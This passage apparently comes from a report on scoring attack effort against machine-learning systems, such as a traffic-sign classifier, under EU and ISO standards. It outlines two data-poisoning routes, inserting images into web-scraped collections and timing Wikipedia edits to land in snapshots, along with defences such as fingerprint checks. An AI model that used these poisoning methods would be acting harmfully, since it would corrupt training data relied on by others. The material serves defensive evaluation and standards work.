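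The attack that Carlini and colleagues describe would score about 5 points: up to a week (1), proficient skill (3), public information (0), easy access (1) and ordinary equipment (0). But the score covers only getting the images into the collection, and the attacker can't change the captions. The manufacturer could block this route by checking each downloaded image against a cryptographic fingerprint taken when the collection was made. Six of the ten collections adopted such checks on the researchers' advice. The checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing, so users lose some good data.

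Attackers can also poison text collections by editing Wikipedia articles just before the site's regular snapshots include them. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict to the minute when a snapshot would reach a given article. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot can capture the false text before they do. The attack requires good timing more than long access, and Wikipedia could defend against it by randomising the order in which it captures articles or by delaying new edits.

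### What current rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph covers attempts by outsiders to alter how a system behaves, including poisoning and adversarial examples, but it doesn't set a scale for how much effort a system should withstand. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to the EU's vehicle legislation, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the sign classifier.

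CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is a draft European standard meant to help companies comply with that paragraph. Germany's public comment period ended on 15 July 2026 (DIN, 2026), and CEN-CENELEC lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The draft defines risk in terms of probability and severity. It does not define attack potential or attack feasibility, and no heading in its table of contents mentions an effort rating.

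Some of the draft's clauses would still fit the claim above. They cover what testers assume about the attacker's knowledge, which events in a system's life call for new tests, and how to decide whether a result is acceptable. But knowledge is only one of the five factors. A European report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, also has a separate category for attacks that require full knowledge of the model.

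The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which may exclude a large sticker. Its broader term "model evasion" covers the sticker, so a manufacturer should define its tests by that term. Otherwise, the manufacturer could test only small pixel changes and omit larger changes that are easy to make.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its scope covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but doesn't mention deliberate attacks or effort ratings. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a safety assurance claim. The sticker claim could supply evidence for such a safety claim, but the manufacturer would have to take the effort rating from ISO/SAE 21434.

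Common Criteria comes closest to what the claim needs. ISO/IEC 25959 would create an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning. The standard was still a working draft when a comment round ended in February 2026, so manufacturers can't use the table yet.

According to the proposal, laboratories need such a table to choose which attacks to examine. About 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. ISO proposes filtering the attacks by assurance level. For low-risk products, evaluators would focus on attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product. For products at significant risk, such as automated supermarket tills, they would examine attacks that have worked on physical objects. For automated driving, they would assume an attacker who knows the training data, the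 model and its defences.

This would save laboratories a lot of reading, but it could lead them to discard the wrong papers. A laboratory assessing a low-risk product might skip a paper that describes a sticker designed with full knowledge of one model. The same sticker could work on the product even if the attacker lacked such knowledge of the product's own model, and the attack would then score 11 points instead of 22. Laboratories should therefore filter attacks by what an attacker would need against the product they are assessing, and try a few of the published patterns before ruling them out.

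Other evaluators want to apply the existing Common Criteria method. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a proposed protection profile (a reusable set of security requirements) for products that use machine learning. Evaluators would perform vulnerability analysis and penetration tests on the AI assets defined in prEN 18282. This evaluation could add the effort rating that the European draft lacks, but the manufacturer would still have to report the success rate separately.
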